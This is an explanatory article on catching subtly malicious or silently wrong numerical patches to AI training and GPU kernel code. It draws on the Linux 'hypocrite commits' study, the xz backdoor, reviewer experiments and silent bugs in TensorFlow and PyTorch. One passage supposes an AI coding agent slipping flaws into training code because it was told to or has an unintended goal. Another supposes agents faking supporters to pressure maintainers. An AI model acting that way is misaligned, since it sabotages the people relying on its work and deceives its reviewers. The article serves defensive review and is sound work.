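# Detecting subtle malicious changes in numerical and GPU kernel code during review

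## What is a numerical change to training code, and who checks it?

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts through repeated arithmetic. The software that does this arithmetic changes constantly. Version 2.14 of PyTorch, an open-source library that many developers use to build and train models, included 2,995 commits (accepted changes) from 487 contributors (PyTorch, 2026). A numerical change is one that alters the numbers the software computes. A malicious patch, or proposed change to the code, could speed up or tidy the training software as promised while deliberately making its arithmetic slightly wrong. The program would still run and the model would still learn, so the error might go unnoticed.

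A silent bug is an error that gives wrong results without a crash or a warning. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) describes one in FlagGems, a library of GPU routines. A function called InstanceNorm rescales data according to its variance. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds a small constant ε to the variance and stores 1/√(variance + ε). To recover the variance, a later step has to square the stored number, invert the result and subtract ε, but FlagGems added ε instead. On typical inputs the resulting error is smaller than the rounding differences that tests have to allow, so the usual tests pass. This bug was presumably an accident, but a deliberate one would look the same in the code.

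### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle. In the forward pass, the framework runs a batch of examples through the model to get outputs. It then computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The backward pass computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with a small change in each weight. The optimizer then moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest optimizer replaces each weight w with w − ηg, where g is the gradient for that weight and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

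Large models train on many GPUs, which adds a stage between the backward pass and the optimizer. In the common arrangement that PyTorch's *Distributed Data Parallel* (2026) documents, every GPU holds a copy of the model and works on different examples, so each computes a different gradient. The GPUs then average their gradients through an all-reduce, a collective operation in which every GPU contributes data and receives the combined result. Because all copies start with the same weights and apply the same averaged gradient, they stay identical. A mistake in the average can therefore give every copy the same wrong weights.

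In PyTorch the whole step takes about four lines of code. The framework breaks the work into operations such as matrix multiplication, and a compiler may fuse several operations into one. The GPU carries out these operations in kernels, functions that run in parallel on many GPU threads. Programmers write kernels in languages such as CUDA C++ and Triton, which compile to PTX, the lowest-level instruction set that Nvidia publicly documents. Errors can enter at any of these levels. Sabotage at the kernel level is also easy to disguise as routine work, because engineers often replace a working kernel with a faster one. Vu and Tan point out that engineers rewrite the same few dozen operations for each GPU generation, number format and programming language.

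### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of these numbers in floating-point formats, which work like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The exponent bits set the range of sizes a format can hold, and the mantissa bits set how close two numbers can be before they round to the same value. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare the two common 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16, in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. The table adds the 32-bit format, fp32.

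| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Next number above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.00000012 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | about 6.6 × 10⁴ | about 1.00098 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.0078 |

Rounding error is the difference between an exact result and the nearest number the format can store. For example, adding 0.001 to a bf16 weight of 1 gives exactly 1.001, but bf16 can't store any number between 1 and about 1.0078. The computer stores 1, the closer of the two, and the update is lost. Training software normally avoids this by keeping a master copy of the weights in fp32.

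It can still go wrong in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and trains on the rewards for them. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that six open-source frameworks kept fp32 master weights but generated the answers with a rounded bf16 copy. On a model with 1.7 billion weights, only 0.4–0.5% of the copy's weights changed at each step, so the copy lagged behind the optimizer by 50 to 150 steps. On 64 logic puzzles, one optimizer step raised the accuracy of an fp32 copy from 0.17 to 0.84, while the bf16 copy stayed at 0.19 for three steps. The mismatch measure the frameworks already tracked stayed close to normal because it compared two sets of outputs that both came from the rounded weights. Comparing the copy with the fp32 master revealed the lag.

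Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. Near 10⁸, neighbouring fp32 numbers are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. Therefore (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. In less extreme cases the differences are tiny, but there can be many of them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment that shuffled and added eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different answers, although their exact sum is zero.

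This is why correct GPU code can give different answers from run to run. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads. If each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an "atomic add"), the order depends on which thread happens to be fastest. Most modern kernels avoid this by fixing the order in advance, which is why Thinking Machines got exactly the same bits each time when it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times. Among the operations common in language models, the main exception is the backward pass of FlashAttention, a fast method for computing attention, which relates the words in a text to one another. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) lists four implementations of attention, three of which have a nondeterministic backward pass by default. Much of the noise therefore enters during the gradient computation, which matters most for training.

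Other differences come from the choice of kernel. PyTorch can time several convolution algorithms and keep the fastest, but because timings are noisy, it may choose a different one next time. Different GPU models also tend to use different kernels for the same multiplication, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

Small numerical differences can grow large during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of a model's initial weights led to a vastly different final model. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) states that bit-for-bit agreement isn't guaranteed between releases, or even between individual commits. A reviewer therefore learns very little from seeing the last few digits change after a patch.

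Engineers can remove much of this noise, though. PyTorch has a setting that forces deterministic algorithms, which are usually slower. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that training runs several commits apart at ByteDance could be matched bit for bit when random seeds, data order and kernel choices were held fixed.

### Four targets

A patch could do its damage in the gradients, the randomness, the precision or the communication between GPUs. Honest programmers change all four regularly.

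Gradients depend on formulas for derivatives, many of which programmers write by hand. For example, PyTorch 2.14 added second derivatives for two functions that measure distances between points, because some calculations failed without them. To check such a patch properly, a reviewer has to redo the calculus or rely on a test of the formulas.

Random numbers set a model's initial weights, shuffle its training data and determine which parts of the model are switched off during training in a technique called dropout. A legitimate change in the same release gave Python programs access to the state of Philox, the generator PyTorch uses for random numbers on GPUs. Such changes are hard to review because properly random output has no single correct value to compare with.

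Precision is the easiest of the four to change. On recent Nvidia GPUs, a one-line setting turns on TF32, which makes matrix multiplication use only the first 10 mantissa bits of each fp32 input. According to PyTorch, most networks train just as well with it. Qi and colleagues switched from bf16 to fp16 for reinforcement learning, which typically takes a few lines of code, and training became more stable. So a small edit with a large numerical effect is not suspicious in itself.

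In communication code, changing the size of the "buckets" into which PyTorch groups gradients before averaging them is harmless. It affects how many exchanges take place and when, but the average is mathematically the same. Changing the order of the exchanges is riskier. PyTorch warns that if GPUs start them in different orders, training may hang or produce wrong results. Unlike a hang, wrong results may go unnoticed.

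### Four checks

A person first checks the change by reading the diff, which lists the changed lines. In Megatron, NVIDIA's framework for training large models, a file maps each part of the code to a group of expert reviewers, according to its guide *How to Submit a PR*. Changes to the core then get a second, lighter review before an engineer merges them.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that code changes per developer at Meta, where PyTorch originated, rose 51% in a year, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. AI tools account for more than 80% of the growth. Meta now lets an automated system called RADAR approve low-risk changes, and RADAR has merged more than 331,000. Meta excludes human-authored changes to open-source code from this process. PyTorch (2026) announced its own version in a playbook for AI coding, limited to maintainers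 who can already approve changes to the files in question.

RADAR estimates risk partly with a model that mainly predicts production incidents. A silent bug might never cause one, so a low score is weak evidence that the arithmetic is right. A sensible remedy is to send every patch that touches derivatives, number formats, random generators or collective operations to a human who knows that code. PyTorch plans a similar safeguard, a waiting period during which a change to an important area cannot be merged without approval from that area's owner.

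Automated tests come next. The standard method for kernels is differential testing, which runs the new kernel and a reference implementation (a trusted, usually slower, version of the same computation) on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Because correct kernels may round differently, the test accepts differences up to a limit, called the tolerance. The InstanceNorm error is within the tolerance. A tighter tolerance would catch more errors, but if it is too tight, correct kernels fail too.

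A proof avoids that trade-off. In equivalence checking, a program runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers and checks whether the resulting formulas are the same. If one kernel computes (x + y)² and the other x² + 2xy + y², algebra shows that they are equal for every x and y. The same algebra would expose the wrong sign in InstanceNorm, however small its effect. But Vu and Tan's checker sometimes returns "unknown", and it works in exact arithmetic, so it ignores rounding by design. A patch that only lowers precision therefore needs a different check, such as measuring its error against a higher-precision reference. Proofs are still rare in practice, and most kernels go into use with differential tests alone.

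If a bad patch gets through all this, the remaining check is the training run, where engineers watch telemetry, chiefly the loss and the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient). Each condenses millions of operations into one number, and Zhou and colleagues warn that this easily dilutes an error in a few of them. Their tool instead compares intermediate results with those of a second run and reports the first place where the bits differ. Two runs with the same tampered kernel could agree perfectly, so it is better to use an older release or an independent kernel for the second run.

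### Who might write the patch

Under these checks, some authors are trusted more than others. An outside contributor starts with very little trust and has to persuade a reviewer. Researchers tried this route in 2020 with "hypocrite commits" to the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system, unrelated to GPU kernels). These patches appeared to fix a minor issue but would have introduced a serious one.

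An insider has already earned some trust. For example, PyTorch (2026) requires at least six accepted commits and no objections from current maintainers before a person can become a maintainer of its build and testing system. Six commits would not deter a patient attacker, who as a maintainer could weaken the tests as well as the code. Requiring independent approval for every change to a numerical test would make weakening the tests harder. An attacker with a stolen account has its owner's standing without having to earn it. This matters especially for automatic approval, which PyTorch describes as "predicated on trust of the author".

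The author may also be an AI agent, a model that writes and submits code with little supervision. It could introduce a flaw because someone told it to, because it has picked up a goal its developers did not intend, or by mistake. The reviewer sees the same diff in each case, and has many diffs to review. One such agent at Meta was landing about 3,000 changes a week when Adams and colleagues wrote, 59% of them without human revisions. AI now generates many PyTorch patches too, but the project's main repository still does not accept AI-generated code that nobody has reviewed.

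## How well do human reviewers catch deliberately flawed patches?

Few experiments have tested how well reviewers catch deliberately flawed patches, because testing a live project means deceiving its maintainers. In the best-known experiment, in August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota emailed flawed patches to Linux kernel developers under false names. None of the flaws got into the kernel, but the researchers and the developers disagree about why. The reason matters because a reviewer who rejects a sabotaged patch for untidy code hasn't noticed the sabotage and might accept a tidier version.

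### A vulnerability with one part missing

Wu and Lu, in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, assume an attacker with no standing in the project. Anyone may send the Linux developers a patch, but a stranger can't expect them to accept a large one, so the attacker sends minor patches that change fewer than 30 lines, fix a small issue and add no features. Such patches look ordinary, since earlier studies found that more than 70% of bug fixes are this small. The maintainers, who decide what goes into their part of the code, are assumed to be honest but short of time. They check patches mostly by reading them, with some help from automated tools.

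A whole vulnerability is hard to fit into a few lines, so Wu and Lu looked for places where most of one already exists. Their main example is the use-after-free, in which a program releases a piece of memory and then uses it, although the memory may by then hold something else. This requires a release, a use, and an order that puts the use after the release. Code that lacks one of these conditions has no bug yet, so bug detectors don't flag it. They call it an "immature vulnerability", and a patch that supplies the missing condition completes it. Their tools found more than 6,000 potential cases in the Linux kernel.

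Wu and Lu give a real, accidental example from the Linux kernel. For many objects, the kernel counts how many parts of the program still need them and frees an object when its count reaches zero. One patch added a line that lowered the count after a device failed to register, which is normally good practice. Here the line gave up the last reference, so the kernel freed the object, and another function then used it and freed it again. The bug lasted five years. A reviewer who read only the changed lines would have seen a sensible fix. To catch the bug, a test would have to force the registration to fail while a memory checker runs, and Wu and Lu recommend this kind of test.

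Wu and Lu collected 138 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that minor patches had introduced, apparently by accident. Minor patches caused 9.8% of the Linux kernel vulnerabilities whose origin and fix they could trace. Maintainers wrote 37% of these harmful patches, compared with 48% of a sample of 500 recent minor patches, so experience seems to reduce such mistakes without preventing them. Wu and Lu then asked why reviewers had missed the flaws. The table lists the main factors they identified and their estimates of the share of flawed patches that maintainers catch when each factor is present.

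| Factor | Why a reviewer may miss the flaw | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | Functions run at the same time, and the flaw appears only in some orders | 19.4% |
| Implicit release | A function frees memory although its name doesn't suggest it | 36.3% |
| Pointer alias | Two names refer to the same memory, so freeing one frees the other | 38.4% |
| Error path | The code runs only after a failure, so tests rarely reach it | 42.0% |
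| Indirect call | The program chooses which function to call only as it runs | 5 of 9 cases |
| Baseline | Comparison group | 56.6% |

Better tools could help with each of these problems. Wu and Lu suggest automated analysis that follows aliases, indirect calls and concurrent functions, along with tests that deliberately trigger failures.

### Where the 19% comes from

The catch rates don't come from the patches that Wu and Lu sent. They come from use-after-free bugs in other people's patches to the Linux kernel between January 2015 and August 2020. The formula is

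catch rate = N_C / (N_C + N_E)

where N_C is the number of flawed patches that maintainers blocked during review, and N_E is the number that they merged and whose flaw somebody found later. A rate of 19.4% means that for every blocked patch involving concurrency, about four got in.

Wu and Lu describe their figures as upper bounds, because flaws that nobody has found yet would add to N_E, the count of merged flaws. That holds only if N_C, the count of blocked patches, is complete, and it probably isn't. A maintainer who asks for a rewrite may get rid of a use-after-free without ever naming it, and a search for blocked bugs would easily miss that patch. The 19.4% estimate would rise to about 32% if there were really twice as many blocked patches, and fall to about 11% if half of the merged flaws were still undiscovered. Wu and Lu publish the percentages without the counts behind them, so it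 is hard to tell how much of the result is due to chance.

A second measure was the time between a flaw's introduction and its repair. Concurrency flaws were again the hardest to detect. Flaws on error paths came second, although they had the highest catch rate of the four factors for which a percentage is reported. This is probably because code on error paths seldom runs, so a flaw there can survive for years even if it isn't especially hard to see in review.

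These rates are also hard to apply to an attacker, who can pick the places where reviewers do worst, while honest contributors make mistakes wherever they happen to be working. An attacker can also try again. If maintainers caught 56.6% of flawed patches and each attempt were independent, the chance of getting at least one of three past them would be 1 − 0.566³, or about 82%. Projects can make repeated attempts harder by recording rejected patches and their authors, though an attacker with several identities would weaken this defence.

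### What happened to the five patches

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board described the experiment in its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021). The researchers gave their side, and included the emails, in the University of Minnesota's *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (2021). Of the five patches sent from the false accounts, three contained a deliberate flaw.

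| Patch | Stated purpose | What happened | Did the reviewer notice the planted flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add an error message to a driver for encryption hardware | The maintainer merged it after a week | There was none: the patch was valid |
| 2 | Fix a memory leak in the text console | A maintainer rejected it within about seven hours | Yes, because it resembled an earlier bad patch |
| 3 | Correct a reference count in a device driver | A reviewer found other problems, and the sender dropped it | No, according to the researchers |
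| 4 | Correct a reference count in a flash-memory driver | The maintainer suggested changes, and the sender then admitted an error | No, according to the researchers |
| 5 | Correct a reference count in firmware code | The maintainer ignored it because the name was known to be false | It was outside the study, sent from the false account by mistake |

The board concluded that developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch and that review had "worked as intended". The emails support the first claim better than the second. On patch 3, the reviewer pointed out a different use-after-free in the same function and didn't mention the planted one. But he also advised moving the release to the end of the function, after the error message that used the object, and this would probably have removed the planted flaw too. On patch 4, the board says the maintainer found the change incorrect, but in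 his email he only suggested putting the new lines in one place and tidying the error handling. The sender then wrote that the patch was wrong.

Patch 2 failed because reviewers remembered that another contributor had sent almost the same change in 2019. The maintainers had merged that change and later reverted it, so the flaw had already passed review once. In the 2020 discussion, the developers considered adding a comment to the code to stop people from "fixing" it again. A test that fails whenever the old mistake returns would be more dependable than a comment or reviewers' memory.

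The paper's own account is less accurate than the board's. Wu and Lu (2020) wrote in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work* that whenever a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they would immediately reveal the flaw and supply a correct version, and that in all three cases the maintainers had agreed not to go ahead with the flawed patch. The published emails do not show this. The maintainer merged patch 1, and the researchers let him because they had by then realised that it was harmless, yet the paper presented it as a hypocrite commit. Patches 2 and 3 never received the approval that was supposed to prompt the researchers to reveal the flaw.

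The IEEE S&P conference, which had accepted the paper, reached a similar view. Four reviewers had put the paper in the top 5% of submissions. But after studying the disclosures, the program committee wrote in its *IEEE S&P’21 Program Committee Statement Regarding The “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (2021) that the description of the patches was ambiguous and in some cases misleading, and that the experiments did not convincingly support the main claims. It also noted that the developers had turned down the three buggy patches for reasons "not necessarily related to the bugs themselves".

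Maintainers stopped all three flawed patches but noticed the planted flaw in only one. Three patches are too few to give a useful detection rate. Even if they were a random sample, no acceptances in three attempts would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true acceptance rate as high as 63%, and one detection in three with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The sample also wasn't random, because Wu and Lu had looked for complicated cases in which a flaw would be hard to see.

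### The re-review of 435 commits

The aftermath provided a larger body of evidence, because developers re-reviewed 435 commits linked to the university, most of them bug fixes from earlier research projects. The Technical Advisory Board reported that 349 were correct and 39 needed fixing. Other developers had already fixed another 25, and the author of one had asked for its removal. Another 12 no longer mattered, mostly because the code was obsolete, and the remaining 9 came from university contributors who predated the research group.

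The 39 include patch 1, which was valid but came from a false identity. That leaves 64 commits, or about 15%, that were wrong when maintainers accepted them. The university says it submitted these in good faith, and the board found no further sabotage. The 15% is the share of accepted patches that were flawed; calculating a miss rate would also require the number of flawed patches that maintainers rejected. Still, ordinary review let through dozens of mistakes by a single group. The second review found many errors that had survived until then, which suggests that reviewers can catch more when they have a reason to be suspicious.

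### Ban, apology and withdrawal

In November 2020, security researchers publicly objected that the study had experimented on people without their consent. The university's ethics board looked at the study only after the experiment and decided it was not human-subjects research. In April 2021, another researcher in Lu's group sent a few poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, suspected a new experiment and called on developers to reject everything from the university. He also began reverting its earlier contributions, which led to the re-review.

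Wu and Lu (2021) apologised in a letter on 26 April and withdrew the paper before the conference committee could vote on retracting it. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) repeated the apology on 9 May and insisted that the April patches were poor but sent in good faith. Kees Cook (2021), a member of the board, accepted the apology the same day and thanked the group for its earlier bug fixes. The board had asked the university to have an experienced developer check its patches before sending them, and warned that the patches would get a "chilly reception" until it did.

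The conference committee thought a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative, with far less potential for harm. Other researchers were already running experiments closer to that design.

### Controlled experiments with reviewers

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had 146 people review a change to a program that manages employees' vacations. Of these reviewers, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The change was about 140 lines long and contained one of two vulnerabilities, assigned at random. One was SQL injection, a standard textbook example, in which the program pasted a user's text straight into a database command, so the user could alter the command. In the other, the program calculated the price of extra vacation days without checking that the number of days was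 positive, so an employee who entered a negative number would receive money instead of paying it.

After the first review, Braz and colleagues told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Sixty people, or 41%, still didn't find it, even though the code on the screen contained everything they needed. Participants were much more likely to detect the vulnerability when the code showed the familiar SQL pattern.

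The vacation bug is the closest of these examples to a numerical bug. The multiplication is valid and gives the right price for every sensible input. To see the problem, a reviewer has to consider which numbers could reach that line and what the result would mean. A test with a negative number would quickly expose the bug, and a check that rejects negative numbers would prevent it.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) later tested whether better instructions help reviewers. They divided 150 people into four groups. One group reviewed a change without special instructions, and a second was told to look for security issues. The other two were also told to look for security issues and were given a checklist, either a general one or a short one tailored to the flaws in that change. Asking people to look for security issues made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability.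 Neither checklist brought a significant further improvement.

Unless asked to, few reviewers seem to think about security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 developers, of whom 105 worked on security-sensitive software. When asked what they focus on during review, only 9 mentioned security.

These participants reviewed unfamiliar code for a study and had nothing at stake if they missed something. A maintainer who has worked on the same file for years would probably do better. But that maintainer also has other patches waiting and normally gets no warning that one of them contains a vulnerability. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what improves detection than of how often a real project would catch an attack.

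### Attackers who earn trust

Wu and Lu's attacker is a stranger, but established contributors often face less scrutiny. In an email reproduced in the University of Minnesota disclosure, Kroah-Hartman explained how Linux developers treat the people who pass on collections of changes: "we don't review their contributions because we trust that they did". He meant that these people had earned a reputation for fixing their mistakes, which someone planning sabotage could also earn.

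In 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches to xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project's maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and should hand over some of the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer, and in February and March 2024 published two releases with a backdoor. The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many servers through SSH, the service administrators use to log in remotely.

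Reviewers had little chance of seeing the xz backdoor in a diff. Jia Tan hid its main part in files that looked like compressed test data. The script that activated it was in the release package that Linux distributors downloaded, but not in the public repository where people read the code. Jia Tan had also arranged for an automated testing service run by Google to disable a feature for xz that the backdoor later relied on. Rebuilding each release from the reviewed code and comparing it with the published package would have exposed the extra script. Requiring an independent reviewer to approve test changes would have made the preparation harder.

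Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the xz backdoor while measuring database performance. He noticed that SSH logins used too much processor time and took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024, when the bad releases had reached mostly test versions of Linux distributions. Code review played no part in the discovery. If the backdoor had been faster, it might have spread much further.

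The xz operation took more than two years of work, but AI agents could make such campaigns easier to run. An agent could write polite replies and invent supporters on many projects at once. Maintainers should therefore give little weight to support from accounts they can't connect to a known person, and should never let outside pressure shorten a review.

### What carries over to numerical code

A reviewer can recognise a use-after-free without knowing what the program is for, because it is a mistake in any program, and a memory checker can report it as it happens. No such general rule exists for arithmetic. The wrong sign in FlagGems' InstanceNorm, for example, is valid code that uses memory correctly, and it is wrong only because it doesn't match the formula. A reviewer who doesn't know the formula, or doesn't take the time to work it out, has no basis for objecting. A project can reduce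 this risk by requiring each numerical patch to include the formula it implements and by having a second person derive that formula independently.

The idea of a missing condition also applies to numerical code, where functions rely on assumptions about one another, such as whether a sum has already been divided by the number of examples. A change can be correct by itself but wrong in combination with a file that the diff doesn't show. Linux developers told Wu and Lu that they don't accept patches against bugs that don't exist yet. Maintainers of training software can be more willing to accept such patches, because a line that stops the program when an assumption fails usually adds little overhead. A test that runs the functions together can check the same assumption.

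Concurrency, the factor that made review hardest in the Linux data, is normal in GPU code, which is a reason to expect reviewers to struggle there too. But the 19% figure can't be assumed to apply to GPU kernels, because it describes one type of memory error in another kind of software. Many GPU kernels also divide their work so regularly that the order in which threads run hardly matters.

Reviewers of numerical code also have an advantage in testing. Wu and Lu count 62% of the Linux kernel as driver code, which is hard to test without the matching device. Most GPU kernels, by contrast, can run on hardware the developers already have, next to a slower reference implementation, so a reviewer who doubts a patch can ask for a comparison on inputs the author didn't choose. Experiments by Braz and colleagues suggest that it would also help to ask the reviewer directly whether the patch changes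 any results and for which inputs. The eightfold improvement in those experiments may not carry over to arithmetic, since the participants were looking for well-known security problems.

A flaw that gets through review is less likely to be found by luck, as the xz backdoor was when someone noticed a delay, because a wrong sign takes no longer to compute than a right one. The symptom would be a slightly worse model, and engineers can usually think of many innocent explanations for that.

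The 2015 Underhanded C Contest gives an idea of how hard a numerical flaw can be to spot. In this public competition, programmers wrote code that looked innocent but was deliberately flawed. The 2015 task, drawn from nuclear disarmament, was to write a short, readable program that compares inspectors' radiation measurements of a warhead with a reference measurement and decides whether the two are close enough to match. The program had to sometimes report a match when there wasn't one.

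Linus Åkesson won the 2015 Underhanded C Contest by exploiting a disagreement between two files about the precision of a number type, though each file looked reasonable alone. Other entrants used NaN ("not a number"), a floating-point value that makes ordinary comparisons false. Developers can guard against the first trick by defining each number type in one shared place and having the compiler check that all files agree, and against the second by rejecting NaN before comparing values. The contest can't provide a detection rate, because the judges knew that every entry was malicious and picked the most convincing ones. It shows that skilled programmers can hide a numerical fault in a few dozen lines that experts find plausible.

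The task also closely resembles differential testing of kernels. A flaw in the code that compares outputs could let many bad kernels pass. Changes to that code therefore deserve at least as much scrutiny as changes to the kernels, and the test suite should include pairs of outputs that the comparison must reject.

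## How long do accidental numerical errors survive in machine-learning software?

Programmers also introduce numerical errors by accident, and some of these errors reach users. Each one that does has passed the same review and tests that a malicious patch would face, so how long accidental silent bugs survive suggests how long deliberate ones could. In the cases with the clearest dates, the accidental bugs lasted from about a year and a half to seven years.

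### Silent bugs in TensorFlow

In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) collected 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface. Three reviewers independently looked for reproducible silent bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed, and they ended up with 77. Users had reported these bugs, so TensorFlow's own tests had missed them.

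The table shows the seven types of bug and the share of 103 surveyed developers who said they had met each type.

| Type | Bugs | Developers who had met it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 23 | 45% | The average loss ignored the smaller size of the last batch |
| Wrong parameter setting | 16 | 48% | A weight kept changing after the user set the learning rate to zero |
| Wrong displayed message | 15 | 34% | A progress bar flooded the screen |
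| Wrong save or reload | 10 | 47% | Accuracy fell from 100% to 50% when the user reloaded a saved model |
| Wrong output shape | 6 | 51% | Keras misreported the dimensions of a layer's output |
| Poor performance | 4 | 55% | Repeated evaluation used more and more memory |
| Wrong structure | 3 | 28% | Keras duplicated a layer |

In the first case, one batch contained two examples with an average loss of 10, and the next contained one example with a loss of 9. Keras averaged the two figures and reported 9.5, although the average over the three examples was 9.67. The error affected only the reported loss. In other software, the same mistake has affected the gradients.

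Tambon and colleagues also rated the impact of each bug from 1, for a cosmetic fault, to 4, for one that changed the model's results. Thirteen of the 23 wrong calculations were rated 4. In the survey, 73% of developers considered silent bugs more problematic than ordinary ones. Developers who had encountered silent bugs may have been more likely to respond, but others may have had them without noticing. One respondent wrote, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway".

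The median repair time in the study was 60 days, and the longest repair took over a year. Repair time starts when a user reports the bug, so it excludes the time the bug went unnoticed.

### Silent bugs in the PyTorch compiler

PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, rewrites a model as faster code that should give the same results as the original, apart from rounding. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) searched two years of PyTorch issues, up to April 2025, and narrowed 2,542 issues down to 116 confirmed bugs that silently made compiled models give wrong outputs. In the second year, PyTorch's developers marked 296 issues as high priority, of which 57 were bugs of this kind and 58 were compiler crashes.

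Of the 116 bugs, 44 arose when the compiler translated or combined mathematical operations. Another 39 involved memory, most often because the program changed an array that a second variable also referred to. Such pointer aliasing also made flaws hard to spot in the Linux kernel. A further 23 arose when the compiler recorded what the model does, and the other 10 had various causes.

One of the recording bugs affected a model that added 1 to a counter on each run and returned the corresponding entry from the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 because the compiler had reused an outdated recording. A test that ran the model once would have passed. Comparing the compiled and original versions over repeated runs, as the model's internal state changes, would catch the error.

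Li and colleagues then tried five automated testing tools on 77 of the bugs. Most of these tools generate many small models and compare their outputs with and without compilation. Together, the five tools found 26 of the bugs, but none of the 15 recording bugs. They also missed 16 bugs in the translation of operations. For 13 of these, at least one tool had tested the faulty operation, but not with the inputs that triggered the error. A reviewer therefore needs to know which values a test covers, not just that the operation has a test.

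The researchers then had a language model alter existing tests to resemble the conditions behind past bugs. The altered tests uncovered 23 previously unknown errors in the latest version of PyTorch at the time, and the developers marked 14 of them as high priority.

### Four cases with dates

Neither study measures how long the bugs were in the code before anyone noticed. Individual cases give a better idea.

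| Error | In the code since | What exposed it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong average in gradient accumulation | 2021 or earlier | Splitting the same batch differently changed the loss | At least three years, longer in some frameworks |
| Missing gradients in DeepSpeed | September 2024 | Comparison with other frameworks | About 19 months |
| Oversized gradient in word2vec | 2013 | Comparison with the correct derivative | At least seven years |
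| Frozen weights on Apple GPUs | PyTorch 2.2.1 or earlier | A user inspected the weights | Until PyTorch 2.4 |

### Gradient accumulation

A large batch may not fit in a GPU's memory. Training software can then split it into mini-batches, add up their gradients and update the weights once at the end. This is called gradient accumulation, and it should give the same update as the whole batch. For a language model, the loss is an average over tokens, the words and word fragments that the model has to predict. If two mini-batches have m and n tokens and average losses a and b, the correct average is

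(ma + nb) / (m + n)

Many frameworks instead computed (a + b)/2, which gives both mini-batches the same weight whatever their length.

Suppose the first mini-batch has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3, and the second has 90 tokens with an average loss of 2. The correct loss is (30 + 180)/100 = 2.1, but the faulty formula gives 2.5. Each token in the short mini-batch counts nine times as much as a token in the long one.

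The same error affects the gradients and can reverse the direction of an update. If the average gradient for some weight is 1 in the short mini-batch and −0.2 in the long one, the correct gradient is (10 − 18)/100 = −0.08, but the faulty calculation gives (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4. Plain gradient descent would then move the weight in the wrong direction.

The faulty loss differs from the correct one by

(n − m)(a − b) / (2(m + n))

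This is exactly zero when the mini-batches are equally long, so a test with equal lengths would pass however tight its tolerance. A test with one short and one long text could expose the error immediately.

Unsloth, which develops training software, reports in *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) that one researcher noticed the gradient accumulation error in 2021 and another rediscovered it in October 2024. A popular explanation was rounding, since gradient accumulation changes how the software adds up the numbers, but the error remained when researchers accumulated in fp32. Unsloth then trained with 16 examples per update, split into different numbers of mini-batches, and the loss was always higher with more mini-batches. When the developers removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, so the fault had to be in that division.

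Rounding played a small part. Unsloth measured the distance between the final weights and those from training on whole batches. The distance was 0.0068 with rounding alone and 0.0196 to 0.0286 with the faulty average.

Within days, Unsloth and Hugging Face, which maintains the widely used Transformers library, worked out a fix. But *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) reports the same error in three other training frameworks. Of these, verl corrected it in November 2025, while OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory still had it when the paper appeared in April 2026.

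Limozin and colleagues trace the faulty average to pretraining code, which packs texts together so that every mini-batch has the same number of tokens. The simple average is correct there, but it became wrong when programmers reused it for fine-tuning, where examples vary in length. A check that stops the program when token counts differ would have exposed the mistake.

The error can also return in custom loss functions. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, these have to include the total number of tokens to get the corrected average. Running the test with unequal lengths on every custom loss function would catch the omission.

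### Missing gradients in DeepSpeed

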